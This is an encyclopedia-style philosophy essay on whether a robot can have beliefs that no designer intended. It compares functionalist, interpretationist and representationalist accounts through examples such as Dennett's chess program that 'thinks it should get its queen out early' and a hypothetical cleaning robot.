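# Beliefs a robot was not designed to have: functionalist and non-realist accounts

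## What it means for a robot to have a belief nobody designed

A robot has an undesigned belief if it believes something that no designer intended it to believe and that nobody built any part of it to carry. Philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs are possible, mainly because they disagree about what a belief is. Some think that having a belief depends on what a system does, or on how its states cause one another and its behaviour, and such patterns can arise without anyone planning them. Others require an inner representation that plays the right role, or a history of selection or learning that gave the representation its meaning. If they are right, a robot can behave just like something that has beliefs without having any.

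### Belief and its content

In philosophy, a belief is roughly the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be true. The word does not suggest doubt, as it does in "I believe so", or imply that the person is thinking about the matter now. Most beliefs are mundane (that one has a head, that the mug is on the desk) and rarely come to mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state, such as belief or desire, directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Reports of these states follow the pattern "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. One person can hope that it will rain while another fears it and a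 third believes it. The content of a belief is P, what the believer takes to be the case.

Whether a robot has beliefs at all is a separate question from which propositions it believes. A designer may have planned for a robot to have beliefs and still be surprised by one of them. A chess program's designers presumably want it to keep track of where the pieces stand, but they may find that it also plays as if it held an opinion about queens that they never gave it.

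Beliefs also differ from desires in that a belief that P is mistaken if P is false, while a desire for P is not. So a robot's state can count as a belief only if the robot could in some sense be wrong, which raises the question of where the standard of correctness comes from if no designer set it.

### The stored-sentence picture

The most familiar account treats a belief as an item in the head. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a representation of this fact in memory. Several days later, Kai starts watching a video about molluscs with a daughter, retrieves the representation, and tells her about the snails. On this account, the belief is the stored item, or the state of having it stored, and it helps to cause the remark.

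In the same entry's robot version, a robot stores in its memory a machine-language sentence whose English translation is "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines it with others according to its rules, and produces the right answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that human thinking works much like this, with sentences in an inborn "language of thought" in place of machine code.

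Representationalism, the general view behind this picture, holds that to believe P is to have an inner representation of P that plays the right part in thought and action. Fodor's language of thought is one version, and other representationalists prefer something more like maps. A representation that plays no such part is not a belief. For example, a robot might have a whole chemistry textbook on a disk that none of its programs ever opens. It would then contain the sentence about water without believing it, because it would never use the sentence to draw conclusions or choose what to do. Philosophers sometimes say that the sentence has to be in the "belief box", a metaphor for playing the right part.

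On this picture, a designer need not have written the sentence. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) imagines a chess system with a rule to construct, in circumstance C, the goal of deploying the currently highest-rated piece. Because of how the system opens, C tends to arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen. The system then constructs the goal of deploying the queen, although its program contains no such instruction. This is a goal, not a belief, but the same mechanism could produce either, and Cummins remarks that it is all too easy to write programs that do unintended things like this. He finds this case boring and is interested instead in a system that brings its queen out early without ever constructing a representation with that content.

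### Four senses of "not designed"

The difference between those two chess systems shows that "nobody designed it" can mean more than one thing. The phrase has at least four senses, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In the mildest sense, a belief is undesigned if no designer intended the system to have that content. Undesigned beliefs in this sense are normal. Setting theology aside, nobody designed Kai or Kai's belief about snails. The lack of such an intention therefore cannot by itself disqualify a belief, or people would have no beliefs. Anyone who thinks it disqualifies a robot's belief needs a reason to treat robots differently. The usual reason is that a machine's states have only derived intentionality, which means that, like words on a page, they have meaning only because someone else gives it to them. If that is right, a machine's states cannot have any content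 that no designer or user gave them. But this is a substantial claim about machines, and it needs an argument.

A content can also be undesigned in the sense that no component has the job of carrying it. This sense is about the system's parts, whereas the first was about its makers, and a content can be undesigned in either sense without being undesigned in the other. In the boring chess system, nobody intended the content, but it is held by a part whose job is to hold goals. Cummins describes a case of the reverse, a program for diagnosing circuit faults that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once the program reaches the instruction about capacitors, the system has the information that the power supply is fine, although no symbol in memory records this. The information follows from the point the program has reached, and programmers rely on such facts all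 the time. Cummins calls this inexplicit information and does not count it as belief.

A belief attributed to a machine can also run against its design, and Cummins has an example of this too. Suppose programmers want a chess system to hold its queen back, so they make it consider its pieces in order, lowest-rated first, and turn to a higher-rated piece only when it finds no acceptable move with a lower one. But they wrote the routine that scores moves with the middle and end of the game in mind, so it rewards aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the system keeps rejecting its pawns and knights, reaches the queen within a few moves, and sends it out. An observer who says that the program thinks it should get its queen out early is attributing to it the opposite of what the programmers intended, so anyone who inferred the program's beliefs from their intentions would get this case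 backwards.

Finally, there may be no designer at all. Something without a designer may still have a history that gives it a function. Certain marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, lead them towards deeper water and away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. Nobody designed the magnets, but many philosophers would say that they have a function because evolution favoured bacteria that had them. A robot that fell together by chance would have neither a designer nor such a history. An artificial neural network, a program that adjusts its own internal connections during training, is harder to place. Engineers choose the training data and the measure of success, but not what the connections come to encode. It is disputed whether such training gives a network's internal states functions, and the answer determines how much of what the network learns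 counts as undesigned in the second sense.

The definition given at the start combines the first two senses of an undesigned belief. It requires that nobody intended the robot to have the belief and that no part of the robot was built to hold it. Content that goes against the design and content in a thing with no designer are more demanding cases of the same phenomenon.

### Realism, non-realism and the positions between them

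Realism about belief is the view that beliefs are robust states with definite content that cause behaviour and form a natural category. A natural category is one that science could discover in the world, as it discovered streptococcus, rather than one that people invented for convenience. Non-realism about belief is the view that belief attributions can be true or useful even though beliefs are not robust inner states of that kind. Realism in this sense is a stronger claim than the everyday claim that people believe things.

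The gap between believing things and having robust beliefs has recently become a topic of its own. The special issue *Unreal Beliefs* (Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski 2025) collects ten replies to a book by the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who argues that beliefs exist but are not real. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski admit that this thesis looks paradoxical. Posłajko's test for reality is, roughly, whether belief is a natural kind with causal powers and a content that natural science can account for, and he thinks belief fails it.

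Fodor is a realist who holds that beliefs are stored sentences that cause behaviour. At the other extreme, eliminativists deny that there are any beliefs. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that belief is a posit of a primitive theory of the mind, and that neuroscience will discard it as chemistry discarded phlogiston. More recently, Jenson (2015) argues that "belief" is too fragile a category to keep, because in psychological studies what people report about their beliefs and what their non-verbal behaviour indicates vary radically. Eliminativism settles the question about robots rather too quickly, since it implies that neither robots nor their engineers have any beliefs, designed or not.

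Most of the discussion concerns positions between these two. Instrumentalists value belief attributions because they are useful, chiefly for prediction. A hard instrumentalist agrees with the eliminativist that there are no beliefs but keeps using the word because it is useful. A soft instrumentalist grants that beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. The equator isn't a visible line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on it. Fictionalists also keep talking about beliefs while doubting or denying that they exist, but they compare this talk to storytelling more than to scientific modelling.

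Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has the beliefs attributed to it by the interpretation that makes most rational sense of its behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that to believe P is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes P would. On both views, a system's inner workings matter only because they produce its behaviour and dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist who contributed to the special issue, groups such views together as superficialism, the view that belief depends only on readily observed facts and not on deep architecture.

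Functionalism has no fixed place on this line. Functionalists say that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, not what it is made of, just as a hard drive is a hard drive whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers. Fodor and Dennett both accepted this, though they agreed on little else about belief.

Ordinary people also take positions on this, often without noticing. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, sorts the ways people might understand a robot's mind into realism, non-realism, eliminativism, reductionism, fictionalism and agnosticism. He treats instrumentalism separately, as a stance about knowledge rather than about what exists. This separation is useful because a warehouse worker who says that the robot thinks the aisle is blocked may only want to predict which way it will turn, and may have no view about whether the robot has a belief.

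A theory can allow robots to have undesigned beliefs and still hold that those beliefs are real. Many functionalists are full realists, and they have no reason to object if a state comes to play the causal role of a belief by accident. Dispositionalists are divided over realism. Posłajko at one point lists dispositionalism among the forerunners of his non-realism, while Brice Bantegnie, another contributor to the collection that Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski edited, asks why beliefs should be any less real for being dispositions. Schwitzgebel accepts the label of realist "with a light touch". A theory that rejects realism may also rule out undesigned beliefs, as eliminativism does by denying that beliefs exist.

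Still, it is understandable that the two often go together. If belief is a matter of patterns in behaviour, then it makes no difference who planned the pattern, and it is less obvious that each belief must have a separate inner state. This idea about belief supports both conclusions without proving either, and a philosopher can accept the first and resist the second.

### Five test cases

The theories come apart most clearly over particular machines, and five of them will do most of the work:

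1. A chess program regularly brings its queen out early, though no part of the program states that it should.
2. A neural network comes out of training with something it learned and nobody set out to teach it.
3. A robot comes together by pure accident, say when lightning strikes a scrapyard, and behaves from then on like one from a factory.
4. A robot acts just as a believer would, but it reads every response off an enormous lookup table, or a human operator steers it by remote control.
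5. A robot stores a perfectly clear sentence that guides nothing it does.

The chess program and the network have makers, but their makers did not plan the content in question. The accidental robot has the right behaviour and the right insides, and lacks only a past. The lookup-table robot raises a problem about internal processing instead. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it, so that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, and still differ in intelligence. With the remote-controlled robot, the right kind of processing does occur, but in the operator's head. The robot with the idle sentence has an inner item with the right content, which the lookup-table robot lacks, but does nothing with it.

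## Functionalism: belief as a causal role that an unplanned state can fill

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. They would therefore not count the idle sentence in the last of these robots as a belief, because nothing the robot does depends on it.

The reference to other mental states separates functionalism from behaviourism, an older view that defined each mental state by the behaviour it disposes a person to produce. Behaviourists had difficulty defining beliefs this way because a belief rarely leads to particular behaviour on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it is going to rain but takes no raincoat or umbrella, because Gene enjoys singing in the rain. A functionalist can say that the belief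 makes people take umbrellas if they also want to stay dry.

### The causal role of belief

Many functionalists never spell out the role that is supposed to make a state a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives a rough list of four causal relations that philosophers have often taken to mark it:

- Inference: if P plainly follows from things a person believes, reflecting on those things typically causes the belief that P, unless the person is already committed to P's being false.
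- Perception: attending to a perceptible property of something, in good conditions, typically causes the belief that the thing has that property.
- Action: believing that an action would bring about some outcome, together with wanting the outcome and having no overriding contrary desire, typically causes an intention to perform the action.
- Assertion: believing that P typically leads to asserting that P, when conditions favour sincerity.

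Beliefs typically result from perception or inference and lead to action and assertion, though there are exceptions, such as a believer who keeps quiet. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to work out this causal role in detail, put most weight on perception and action. None of these four relations depends on anyone intending the believer to have the belief.

### The robot in the hallway

Suppose a cleaning robot works nights in an office building. Its engineers gave it wheels, sensors, a list of jobs and a learning program that adjusts its internal connections so that it finishes more jobs and gets stuck less often. After a few months it has developed an internal state, H, that nobody planned. Wheel slip in the hallway switches H on. While H is on, the robot detours through the kitchen, puts off cleaning the hallway until later in the night, and sends the caretaker a hazard report.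 Is H the belief that the hallway floor is wet?

H seems likely to fill the perceptual part of a belief's causal role, because slipping wheels are a fair sign of a wet floor and this robot has no better way of sensing one. But wet floors must typically switch H on and dry floors leave it off. If a worn tyre switches H on just as readily, H looks more like a state about the wheels.

The detour through the kitchen is harder to assess, because a reflex could produce it too. The engineers could test for this by changing the robot's goals, for example by giving it the job of mopping up spills. If H then sends the robot into the hallway with a mop, H is combining with the robot's goals as a belief combines with desires. If the robot still goes through the kitchen, H is closer to an aversion to the hallway. The postponed job is modest evidence for the belief, since it shows that H affects the robot's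 planning as well as its steering.

H fails on inference as described, because only wheel slip causes it. It would do better if the robot could also use a learned link between burst pipes and wet floors to enter H after receiving a message about a burst pipe above the hallway. Whether the robot asserts that the floor is wet depends on how specific its hazard report is. If it sends the same code for a wet floor, a broken tile and a sleeping dog, it has reported a hazard but has not asserted that the floor is wet.

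So H could be anything from a reflex to a belief, depending on details of its actual or possible causes and effects that the short description leaves out. A functionalist who shares Loar's priorities might accept H as a belief if it did well on perception and action, even if its results on the rest were mixed. The engineers' surprise at finding H would have no bearing on whether it is a belief.

### Defining all the mental terms at once

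This account appears circular because it explains belief partly by what belief does in combination with desire, and would have to explain desire partly by what it does in combination with belief. The standard solution comes from the philosopher David Lewis.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to show how terms can be defined by roles. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other details, Y set a time bomb in the attic and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The names are new and the detective never defines them, but the audience understands the story. "X" means whoever did what X does in the story, and likewise for "Y" and "Z". If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, respectively, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

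Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. He collects the platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how stimuli, mental states and responses cause one another. He joins them into one long sentence, replaces every mental term with a variable, and puts "there are states such that" at the front. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who invented the technique. It contains words for stimuli, responses and causation, but none for mental states.

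A toy theory of the cleaning robot shows how this works. It has three clauses: wheel slip causes the belief that the floor is wet, getting stuck causes the desire to keep moving, and the belief and the desire together cause a detour. Its Ramsey sentence is:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ (wheel slip causes x₁ & getting stuck causes x₂ & x₁ and x₂ together cause a detour)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, shows how to turn such a sentence into a definition by adding a clause about who is in the state:

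y believes that the floor is wet if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [(wheel slip causes x₁ & getting stuck causes x₂ & x₁ and x₂ together cause a detour) & y is in x₁]

Replacing "y is in x₁" with "y is in x₂" gives the definition of the desire. Neither definition uses "belief" or "desire" on its right-hand side, so the definitions are no longer circular. Block quotes the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who said that the concepts of purpose, perception and belief "must be introduced together or not at all".

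Under a toy theory, far too many things would have beliefs. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, points out that a theory of pain with two or three clauses would be true of an easily built gadget with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch". The full set of platitudes is much harder to satisfy. Lewis suggests treating belief as a single state that relates a person to a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number. The platitudes then apply to every proposition at once, so the one about action, for example, covers all actions and all outcomes. H can fill its role in such a theory only if the robot has many other states to fill the other roles, so a machine with H and little else would have no beliefs.

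A state need not satisfy every platitude to count as a belief, however. Lewis allows that some platitudes may be wrong, and that a mental term can name whatever fits the theory best, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. This matters for robots because the platitudes define belief together with pain, hope and much else that a cleaning robot presumably lacks. A functionalist who demanded a perfect fit would have to deny beliefs to people who cannot feel pain. But it is hard to say how close the fit must be, or which platitudes are essential to belief, and a functionalist must answer these questions to reach a firm verdict on the robot.

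### What a state does and what it is for

The word "functionalism" can lead readers to confuse a state's causal role, which is what it does or would do in various circumstances, with its designed function, which is what somebody built it to do. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the designed function of detecting smoke, although it no longer detects any. A thing can also fill a causal role it wasn't designed for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) suggests that one might count anything that traps or kills mice as a mousetrap. By that standard, a bucket that mice keep falling into is a mousetrap, even if its owner put it there to catch a leak.

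A standard functionalist judges whether a state is a belief by its causal role alone. Suppose a rival company builds a robot with a dedicated wet-floor detector, whose output has exactly the causes and effects that H has. The two states differ in designed function but share a causal role, so a functionalist who grants the belief to one robot must grant it to the other. The robot that lightning assembled in a scrapyard would also have the belief if one of its states had that role.

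The scrapyard robot would not share every mental state with a factory robot, though. Block imagines a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate is functionally equivalent to the original, but it does not remember a bar mitzvah, because it never had one. Likewise, the scrapyard robot might believe that it left the factory in March, but it could not remember or know this. Block concludes that functionalism can at best apply to "narrow" mental states, which depend only on what is within the person.

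### Common sense, science and machines unlike us

Lewis's method works on any psychological theory, and functionalists disagree about which one to use. Commonsense functionalists, such as Lewis and Armstrong, use everyday platitudes about the mind and treat the results as analyses of what mental words mean. Psychofunctionalists, such as Fodor and Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, use scientific psychology, including findings that no layperson would guess.

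The choice of standard matters a great deal for machines. The robot believes that the floor is wet, by the commonsense standard, if enough of what everyone knows about belief is true of it. The psychofunctionalist standard requires its states to fit the laws of the best scientific psychology. If that means human psychology, with its particular patterns of forgetting and error, H almost certainly fails to meet the standard, however sensibly the robot behaves.

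Block calls a theory liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. He thinks psychofunctionalism is chauvinist, and asks us to imagine Martians who read our novels, study our science and trade with us. Psychologists then discover that the Martian mind works quite differently inside. Perhaps it relies on memory where ours relies on calculation, or starts with many axioms and few rules of inference where ours does the opposite. Block says it would be absurd to conclude that the Martians had never believed anything. A psychofunctionalist could appeal to a universal psychology that covers Martians and machines as well as people, but nobody has one, and someone would first have to decide which creatures it should cover.

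The commonsense version has the opposite problem, which shows up in how it describes inputs and outputs. If these are nerve impulses, no machine without neurons qualifies. If they are movements of arms and legs, snake-like creatures don't qualify. If a functionalist describes them only as "input 1" and "output 1", almost anything with enough structure could qualify. Block imagines a rich sheik who manipulates the Bolivian economy until its credits and debits mirror the pattern of his own mental states, and takes it as given that the economy would still have no mind. The hallway robot's inputs and outputs are at least similar in kind to ours, since it bumps into things and moves around them. A functionalist could probably find a description that includes the robot and excludes the Bolivian economy, but Block doubts that any description would get every possible case right.

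Functionalists also disagree about whether a mental state is the role or whatever fills it. Block illustrates the disagreement with a carburettor. A role functionalist says that being a carburettor consists in mixing petrol and air and passing the mixture on. A realiser functionalist says that the carburettor is the object that does this, which may be a different kind of object in a Mercedes than in a Ford. Suppose that H qualifies as a belief and that the caretaker has also noticed the puddle. According to the role functionalist, the robot and the caretaker are in the same mental state, since each has something that plays the wet-floor role. According to the realiser functionalist, they are in different states that play the same role, because the caretaker's belief is a pattern of neural activity and the robot's is a pattern of electrical activity. The robot believes that the floor is wet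 on both views, so for machines this dispute matters much less than the one about common sense and science.

Lewis was a realiser functionalist, but a condition he added later could matter more for the robot. As Schwitzgebel explains in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), Lewis wanted to allow for a madman whose pain has strange causes and effects, so he required only that the state play the role of pain in an "appropriate population". Ideally, this population is our own, it is a natural kind such as a species, and the creature belongs to it and is not exceptional in it. Martians are not members of our population, but they meet the other three criteria in their own, which is enough. The robot is harder to place because a product line is hardly a natural kind, and if only this unit developed H, it is exceptional among its own model.

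### Whether the role fixes what the belief is about

If H passes every test for being a belief, it might still be the belief that the floor is slippery, or that wheels don't grip there. These contents are usually true together in this building, so a theory of belief has to explain why H has one and not another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more general form of this objection, which it attributes to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau among others. A state can play a causal role in a system without representing how things are outside it. If representing something depends on having the function of indicating it, as with the bacteria's magnets, then it depends partly on evolution or learning. Two states could then play exactly the same role now but represent different things because their histories differ. The entry describes three possible replies.

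One reply, known as conceptual role semantics, is that causes and effects do fix content. On this view, a state has the content P if its causal relations to other states mirror P's logical and evidential relations to other propositions. H would then mean that the floor is wet, and not merely slippery, if it led the robot to expect the floor to dry. The postponed job matters again here, because coming back in three hours makes sense if the floor is wet but not if the tiles are slippery. This reply allows for undesigned beliefs most readily, because learned connections can settle the content without anyone's help.

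Functionalism faces a well-known difficulty. Putnam raised it with a story about Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes and taps contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. Many philosophers think that people there have no beliefs about water, even if their thoughts play the same inner roles as ours. An identical robot might work in a building where a machine leaks a clear solvent that makes wheels slip and evaporates overnight. Its version of H would have the same inner role, but it would be odd to say that the robot has a belief about water. A functionalist can respond by counting water and solvent themselves among the causes, instead of stopping at the wheel sensors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "long-arm" theory. The two robots' states then have different roles, and what the robots believe depends on their surroundings as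 well as their circuits.

Another reply is to concede that causal role makes H a representation but does not fully determine what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this seems to abandon full-blown functionalism. What an undesigned belief is about, if anything, then also depends on what supplies the rest of its content. H can still be about wet floors if a causal link to them is enough, but it is about nothing if a designer's intention is required.

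The remaining reply is to loosen the standard for a typical cause. Perhaps it is enough that wet floors caused H while the robot was learning, even if only worn tyres cause it now. This brings functionalism close to teleosemantics, which ties content to functions acquired through selection, learning or design. On this view, H keeps its content because of the robot's months in the hallway, but the scrapyard robot has no history that could give its states content when it first moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply easier to combine with Lewis's later functionalism than with Putnam's, and says that philosophers have not discussed the issue enough.

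Lewis in particular may face a further problem. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that his way of constructing definitions leaves beliefs and desires maximally indeterminate. The definitions rely on what is statistically normal in a population, and one could swap the states of particular individuals without changing what is normal. One could then interpret anyone as having any internally consistent set of beliefs and desires. The paper does not present this as a reason to give up commonsense functionalism. If the argument works, though, Lewis's definitions give no more support to the claim that H concerns a wet floor than to any other consistent reading of the robot.

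### Realist and non-realist functionalists

Lewis and Block both present functionalism as a view on which mental states exist. In Lewis's story, X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard, rather than shadowy theoretical people. Block similarly points out that functional definitions contain the words "there is a state", so nothing satisfies them unless it has such a state. If the robot satisfies the definition of the wet-floor belief, then something in it is causing the detours.

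An eliminativist can accept Lewis's account of what "belief" means and still deny that there are any beliefs. According to Lewis, if nothing comes close enough to fitting the platitudes, "belief" names nothing, just as "X" would name nothing if the detective had made the story up. Dennett combines functionalism with interpretationism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an interpretationist has to treat the functional states as posits of an interpretative scheme. H would then be something an observer attributes to the robot to make sense of what it does, and engineers might find no single item in its memory that corresponds to H.

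Realism about belief, as defined earlier, also requires definite content, effects on behaviour and a natural category, and a functionalist can doubt any of these. Whether the belief has definite content depends on the replies just discussed. Its effect on behaviour is in doubt because, if the electrical activity in the robot's circuits completely explains the detour, it is unclear what is left for the belief to explain. Realiser functionalists can answer easily, because they identify the belief with the electrical activity. Role functionalists need a different answer, and some say that the belief is a cause if the robot would not have made the detour without it, because they take causation to be a kind of dependence. Psychofunctionalists expect science to show that belief is a natural category, since they take their definition from science. Commonsense functionalists need only the platitudes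 to be roughly true, so they can accept that the robot believes the floor is wet even if a mature science of the mind does not use the word "belief".

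## The intentional stance and the chess program that wants its queen out early

A functionalist looks inside the robot for a state with the right causes and effects, whereas Daniel Dennett started with an observer who wants to predict what the robot will do next. In his view, if the observer can reliably predict a wide range of the robot's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, that is enough for the robot to have beliefs. Dennett (1981) called this claim "perverse" in *True Believers*, but defended it.

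### Three ways to predict a machine

To predict what a chess computer will do from the physical stance, an observer works out what it is made of and what acts on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The method should always work in principle, but nobody could use it to predict a chess move, because that would mean tracking the charge in every transistor.

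From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This shortcut predicts only designed behaviour, so the observer must go back to physics to predict what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium. The observer could predict the chess computer's moves by working through its program by hand, but that would take far too long to be useful during a game.

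An observer taking the intentional stance ignores the program too. They treat the computer as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. For example, it ought to know where the pieces stand, and that if it takes a certain knight, it will lose a rook a few moves later. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep the rook. The observer assumes it will act on these beliefs to get what it wants, and so predicts that it will leave the knight alone. This rarely singles out one move, but Dennett pointed out that it reduces the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

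People can take the intentional stance towards anything, but they cannot choose whether it works. Dennett compared it with astrology. If astrologers could use birth dates to predict what certain people would do, those people would be "astrological systems". As far as anyone knows, no such systems exist, but there are plenty of intentional systems, Dennett's term for things whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in many ways by taking the intentional stance.

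### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement by tracking particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. It seems to follow that we have beliefs only relative to observers who can't predict our behavior without attributing beliefs to us.

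Dennett replied that the Martians could predict everything and still miss a real pattern. They might foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, yet not see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined a Martian in a prediction contest with an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away. Without the concept of belief, the Martian would think the Earthling's success was magic.

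In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used pictures made of dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Each picture, or frame, had ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black squares, a pattern he called "bar code". His program added varying amounts of random noise to the frames, so one was almost perfect, others were speckled, and in one the squares were no longer visible.

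One way to send somebody an exact copy of a frame is to list the colour of every dot. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. A nearly perfect frame can be described more briefly as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others". Dennett borrowed the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

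The saving shrinks as the noise grows. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so if nine dots are wrong, a list of the exceptions takes about 90 bits, and the rule for bar code adds little. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 takes 2,250 bits, more than the bit map's 900, although an ideal code would need only about 730. If half of them are wrong, bar code saves nothing. Dennett thought it made little sense to speak of a pattern in that frame, even though the program that printed it was designed to start from bar code.

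Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to beliefs. The game is played on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. This rule is the entire physics of the Life world, but it produces clusters that travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer out of them and have it play chess. An observer who used only the physics would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to find the next move. Someone who realised what the cells were doing could predict it by asking which move was best for White. That prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine,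 but it would take far less work.

### "It thinks it should get its queen out early"

Dennett's best-known example of an undesigned belief comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program, criticising a rival program, told Dennett, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because, the designer said, one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many levels of explicit representation, but nothing at any level meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". In the passage, which Cummins quotes at the start of his reply, Dennett called such features emergent "in an entirely innocent way", meaning that they result from ordinary computational processes that an engineer could identify.

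An early queen is usually a mistake, since the opponent can attack it while bringing out lesser pieces. An observer who took the intentional stance and assumed that the program knew this would predict its openings wrongly. The designer's remark corrects the prediction by attributing one false belief to the program, which explains the queen moves and lets the observer go on treating the program as rational in other respects. For Dennett, a system has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. If no other interpretation does better, the program really does think that it should get its queen out early, and this is a belief it was not designed to have.

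If the cause is a scoring routine that rewards aggression, as in one of the versions Cummins imagined, one could instead say that the program thinks aggressive openings are best. By Dennett's criterion, this might be the better attribution, because it would predict the early queen and perhaps some other rash moves as well. But nobody designed the program to think that either, so it would still have an undesigned belief, though a different one.

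### Fodor's reply

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor distinguished the rules that a machine follows from the thoughts that it has. He allowed that rules may be implicit. This is hard to deny, because a machine that had to look up a written rule before doing anything would need another rule for looking it up. But he held that if a thought plays a part in the machine's reasoning, its content must be explicit, meaning that the machine must contain a representation with that content. On this view, the designer had described a rule that the rival program followed as if it were a thought.

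Two imaginary programs, Habit and Memo, test this reply. Both bring their queens out early. Habit does so because of how its instructions interact. Memo has an entry in its memory meaning that early queen moves are strong, and consults it when planning. Fodor would credit only Memo with the belief. If both programs kept losing games because of these moves, Memo could revise the entry, provided it can learn from its results, but Habit would continue until someone rewrote it. Memo could also use the entry to predict its opponents' moves, whereas Habit has nothing it could use in this way. People expect a believer to be able to revise an opinion and reason from it, so these differences support Fodor.

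They are less of a problem for Dennett than they seem, because they all show up in behaviour. An observer who watched long enough would predict Habit and Memo differently, and could credit Memo with an opinion and Habit with something less. Fodor and Dennett disagree more sharply about a chess program that brings its queen out early, expects its opponents to do the same, and gives up these moves after enough losses. Engineers can find nothing in the program that means "early queen moves are strong". Dennett still has good reason to say that it believed this. Fodor must say either that the engineers have missed the representation or that there was no belief.

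The same question arises about people. A chess teacher might say that a pupil thinks she should get her queen out early, even if she has never considered the matter. If she has no stored representation with that content, Fodor's reply implies that the teacher has only described how she plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents representationalism as a claim about central cases of belief, so the pupil could still have the belief in some looser sense. But then it is unclear why the chess program could not have it in that sense too.

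Dennett expected some version of Fodor's language of thought to prove correct, because a brain has to cope with an enormous number of possible combinations and nobody had worked out another way for it to do so. But he warned against confusing the claim that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern in what people do with the claim that a roughly matching pattern inside their brains produces it. He thought the evidence for the first claim was beyond doubt and the second was a reasonable guess.

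Dennett later showed how such a pattern could appear without a matching process behind it. He made a new frame by scattering black dots around five evenly spaced centres, which gave five blurred bands. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the frame and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. The bands gradually sharpened until they looked like bar code, although no step specified ten black dots followed by ten white.

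### Executing a rule without believing it

Cummins also denied that the program believed it should get its queen out early. To explain why inexplicit information, like that in his fault-finding program, is not belief, he supposed that the chess program does contain an instruction to deploy the queen early. The programmer presumably believes this is good play, but according to Cummins the chess system does not, because it executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. Even if the instruction is in a file on a disk, the software that runs the program reads the file, and the chess system does not.

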